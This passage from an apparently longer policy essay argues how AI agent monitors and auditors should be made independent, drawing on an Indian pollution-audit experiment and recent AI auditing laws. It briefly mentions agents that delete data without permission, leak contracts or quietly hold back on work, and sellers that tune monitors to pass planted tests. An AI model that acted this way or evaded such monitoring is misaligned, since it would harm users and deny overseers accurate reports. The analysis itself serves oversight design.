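Duflo and her colleagues also studied the problem in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hire and pay. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

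In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new arrangement:

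- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

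Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new arrangement cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from giving the work to more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher than the 57.3% at the other plants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

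The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behavior only where the plants expected a penalty. An honest report on an AI company may likewise achieve little if nobody can make the company act on it.

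Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the package contributed, because they introduced most of it together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeated their readings, auditors could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately, and repeat checks alone would not stop them from seeking business by being known as lenient. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over time the people doing the repeat checks might start to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

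### Copying the reform with only a few assessors

Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year and 34 in its second, all trained to take the same measurements. OpenAI's four embedded assessors each have a different speciality, so random assignment might give Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, the job of checking how staff respond to alarms. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points to a shortage of testers and notes that testing still relies on AI companies cooperating voluntarily.

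Assessors also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and her colleagues expected financial auditors to have the same difficulty and suggested assigning them for longer than a year. A regulator could choose among the two or three teams suited to a job and keep that team in place for several years. The choice would hardly be random, but the company could no longer pick a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one.

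Central payment would be easier to copy, since it works with any number of assessors. AI companies could pay into a fund according to their size, and someone else could choose the assessors. Anthropic has said it would prefer a pooled fund or government money to paying evaluators itself. Better pay might also attract more people to the field. In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of the work, more auditors applied than the experiment could use.

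The repeat checks would need the most changes. A second inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chemical at the same pipe, but most agent runs contain no harm to find. In the earlier example of a million runs, the monitor missed one harmful run. A team that rechecked a random 20% would read 200,000 runs and have only a one-in-five chance of including the missed one, so its time would be better spent on planted cases.

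Paying for accuracy is also safe only where someone knows the right answer. Two competent teams could honestly disagree about how much AI is speeding up a company's research, as METR acknowledged about its own estimate. If assessors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second team, they would learn to guess that team's conclusion.

One advantage of a small field is that everyone knows the assessors by name. Duflo and her colleagues thought auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, even when the companies they audit hire them. But they added that recent American history showed this incentive was not reliable without a regulator.

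### Laws and bills on AI auditors

Several American states and some members of Congress want governments to approve the organisations that check AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws along these lines on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The register must open by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

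Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the original model for SB 813, in which companies would volunteer for certification in exchange for some protection from legal liability. The bill stalled in 2025. That year's version required applicants to audit their own independence, including their boards and funding, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, requires procedures for considering whether to suspend an organisation over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or cybersecurity lapses.

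AB 1405 forbids an auditor to take on an audit if it has an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, according to the summary published by CalMatters. It also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. A 2025 version banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A long ban could be hard to apply in a field where the few qualified people move between AI companies and the groups that test them.

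That 2025 version also barred auditors from having any financial interest in the audited company except the audit fee. That exception is a large one if the company chooses the auditor, and the safeguards in Gujarat left the same conflict of interest in place.

Other states have chosen different approaches. In July 2026 Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory for major developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification and backed SB 813. A Minnesota bill would license verification organisations (Minnesota Legislature). Virginia ordered a study of the idea, including the feasibility of a licensing scheme, with a report due by November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*).

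Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), released a draft AI law in June 2026 that named independent verification organisations. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would license competing verifiers and hold both them and the AI companies to the same standard of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk. Fathom welcomed the bill. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can, provided the verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes.

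Competition among verifiers could fail as it did in Gujarat, where plants paid less for audits than honest ones cost. If AI companies can choose their verifier, they can reward the cheapest or most lenient. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes would help with frequent failures but would do less about a rare catastrophe, because a careless verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong.

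### Amodei's plan and its opponents

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make outside checks of frontier AI compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for the law, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast the technology advances. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes how it would work. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" and disclose serious incidents. The government could stop a company from releasing a model, using it internally, or training a new one.

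Amodei argues that a single company that ignored voluntary rules could put the public at risk. Anthropic has a commercial interest in binding its competitors to practices it has already adopted, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. An AI company can currently end an embedded assessment by declining to renew it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His point about fixed costs is partly arithmetic, since a $2 million audit would take 0.01% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 20% if it is a start-up earning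 $10 million. A law could avoid this by covering only the largest developers, as Illinois's does.

Sacks's point about custom models is harder to answer. Exempting them would leave out many of the agents that businesses use, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. But sending an auditor to every business that adapts a model is impractical. For those agents, accrediting the monitoring products that businesses buy may be more useful, since one audit could then serve thousands of customers.

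OpenAI supported both California laws and has published its own plan for federal rules, which includes outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan reads as a list of duties and doesn't state the prerequisites that some of them, including the audits, depend on. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because they created a separate regime for one state while national and international standards were still developing. Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai supported an earlier version of AB 1405, and industry associations including TechCA opposed it, according to another analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

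The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but Congress has passed no AI legislation since. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects them to try to regulate AI, and he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Monitors that also sell agents

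A monitor can have a conflict of interest even if the right customer pays for it. DoubleVerify sells advertisers both checks on where their ads ran and tools that improve their campaigns' results. In June 2026 it launched DV Neura, a "cognitive engine" that links its verification data to the running of campaigns, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Makes Brand Safety Agentic, Deploys 'Cognitive Engine'* (2026). *Warum agentische Werbung klare Mediaregeln braucht* (2026), in the German trade magazine W&V, explains that the product is meant to bring verification, content classification, optimisation and the measurement of results closer together.

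Advertisers have good reason to want this, because a check made during campaign planning can prevent waste that a later report could only record. But DoubleVerify would then be grading ads its own software helped choose, so an advertiser would learn more by having another vendor measure a sample of the same campaign.

The conflict would be greater if a company that monitored agents also sold them. Suppose a business is choosing between the monitoring company's own agent and a rival's, and each misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 runs. If the monitor catches 90% of the rival's bad runs but only 60% of its own agent's, it reports 18 for the rival and 12 for its own. This could happen without anyone cheating, because AI models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, so a monitor built on the same model as the agent may overlook the agent's errors.

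US law restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, as Duflo and colleagues note. A similar rule for AI could forbid a company to be the only monitor of agents it sells. Banning companies from monitoring their own agents at all would weaken monitoring now, because the companies that build agents know most about how they fail, and Anthropic's own classifier catches many actions that human reviewers miss. The company could still run the first check, while someone with nothing to sell tested how well that check works.

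Assessors can have conflicts of interest too. Apollo Research and Transluce should at least disclose, alongside their findings, any sales of their monitoring tools to the AI companies they assess.

### What a monitor has to see

A monitor of agents needs records that only the customer or the AI company has, and which ones it needs depends on what it is supposed to find out:

| What the monitor checks | What it has to see | Whose information this exposes |
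|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent kept to its instructions | The request, the permissions and each action | The user's |
| Whether an action had the result the agent reported | The order, payment or file that changed | The user's and that of anyone named there |
| Whether the agent held back on some kinds of work | Results from hundreds of similar tasks | Many users' |
| Whether the monitor itself kept running | A log that the agent can't alter | Almost nobody's |

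The privacy objection is strongest for people who never chose to use the agent. An agent that sorts someone's email reads messages from patients, job applicants or relatives. These people never agreed to let a monitoring company read their messages too, and the user can't consent for them.

A business could run the monitor on its own computers and send the seller only the number of alarms of each kind. The messages would stay with the business, but the seller could not study the monitor's mistakes, so the monitor would improve more slowly. The business could also release a few runs with the names removed, but this can remove evidence. For example, whether an agent leaked a contract by emailing it to "Maria" depends on whether she is a colleague or works for a competitor.

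Most businesses would probably need a compromise in which software reads everything, a person reads only the runs the software flags, and the seller gets a run only if the customer releases it. An outside auditor could check a random sample on the customer's premises. The log that shows whether the monitor was running contains so little private information that there is hardly any excuse for withholding it.

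### What a certificate should say

Anyone who accredits monitors of agents will have to decide what the certificate covers. California's laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Such an audit is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions a monitor misses. A company that passed could honestly describe its product as "independently audited", and many customers would take this to mean the product works, much as advertisers misunderstood the Media Rating Council's accreditations.

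ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* reproduces a version of the bill under which the auditor's report would have to include the results and the documents needed to support them. The auditor would give this report to the audited company. Customers of a monitor would need at least a short public version, which might state:

- the exact version of the monitor, and the agents it was tested on
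- which records it reads and which it ignores
- whether it stops an action beforehand or reports it afterwards
- the misses and false alarms for each kind of behaviour, with the number of cases
- the kinds of behaviour that nobody tested
- who chose the auditor and who paid

An invented entry could read: "Version 4 missed 31 of 500 planted attempts to delete data without permission, and stopped 12 of 3,000 permitted deletions. It does not read the contents of changed files. Fraud was not tested." A buyer whose agents handle invoices would see at once that the certificate was of little use to them.

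The certificate should also expire when the seller changes the monitor. Annual audits suit a measurement method that changes little for years, but a seller can replace the AI model inside a monitor overnight. Repeating the full audit after every change would be too expensive. An auditor could instead rerun the planted cases automatically after each change and inspect staff and procedures once a year. The auditor would have to keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly, or the seller could tune the monitor to pass.

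### Testing a monitor without permission

Certificates depend on tests the seller has agreed to. Outsiders who test without being asked may find what an audit missed, but they risk a lawsuit like the one DoubleVerify brought against Adalytics. A small research group might withdraw an accurate report because it could not pay for a legal defence.

California's register could add some uncertainty for people who test a monitor from the outside, as an ordinary customer could. Such testing is probably not a covered audit, because the definition concerns the audited company's internal systems and its compliance with state law. But from 2029 a company might argue that an unwelcome tester should have registered. A sentence in the law exempting independent research would remove the doubt.

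A broader legal protection would let courts dismiss such lawsuits early. Companies can fairly reply that bad tests do harm. A flawed report could lead a business to switch off a monitor that was catching 99 of every 100 harmful runs. Attackers could also use a report to learn how to get past the monitor, and a competitor could present an advertisement as research.

Lawmakers could meet most of these concerns by protecting only testers who follow certain rules. Testers might have to publish their method, ask the company for comment, give it time to fix any weakness that attackers could use, state what the test did not measure, and disclose any competing business. A judge should be able to check whether a tester followed the rules from a few documents. If protection depended on whether a test was "fair", the two sides could argue about that for years, and the tester would still have to pay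 for the defence.

The protection should not exclude testers just because they sell a rival product, since few people outside Adalytics had both the skill and a reason to search years of bot records. Readers can allow for a tester's commercial interest if they know about it. A tester who knowingly publishes something false should still be liable.

### Appeals for people wrongly blocked

An agent's user will usually notice when a monitor stops the agent's work, but other people affected may not. Suppose thousands of businesses use the same monitor for the agents that buy their supplies, and it wrongly classifies a small online shop as a scam. The shop's orders would fall, but it would get no message explaining why. News publishers were in the same position when they could not see the keyword lists that kept ads off their pages.

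Existing proposals barely address how a shop could get a mistaken rating corrected. According to Plural Policy, an earlier version of AB 1405 would have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state. But a monitor can misjudge a shop without any misconduct, and punishing an auditor would not by itself correct the rating.

For appeals to work, the monitor's seller would have to let people look up their rating, explain it, and have a person review it within a few days. Any correction would then have to reach every customer that uses the rating. Sellers may object that explanations would help real scammers. They could name the category, such as "suspected payment fraud", and withhold the exact signals, though some scammers would still learn something. Medical suppliers or charities that lose money each day they wait might reasonably get a faster review.

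Reviewing appeals seems manageable. In the example of a million runs, the monitor raised 9,999 false alarms. If people appealed against 5% of them and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours, a tenth of the time needed to investigate every alarm.

Sellers should also publish what share of appeals succeed for each kind of decision, because a high rate in one category would reveal a fault that doesn't show in the overall average. A low number of appeals would be much weaker evidence of how well a monitor works, since people can't appeal a block they don't know about.
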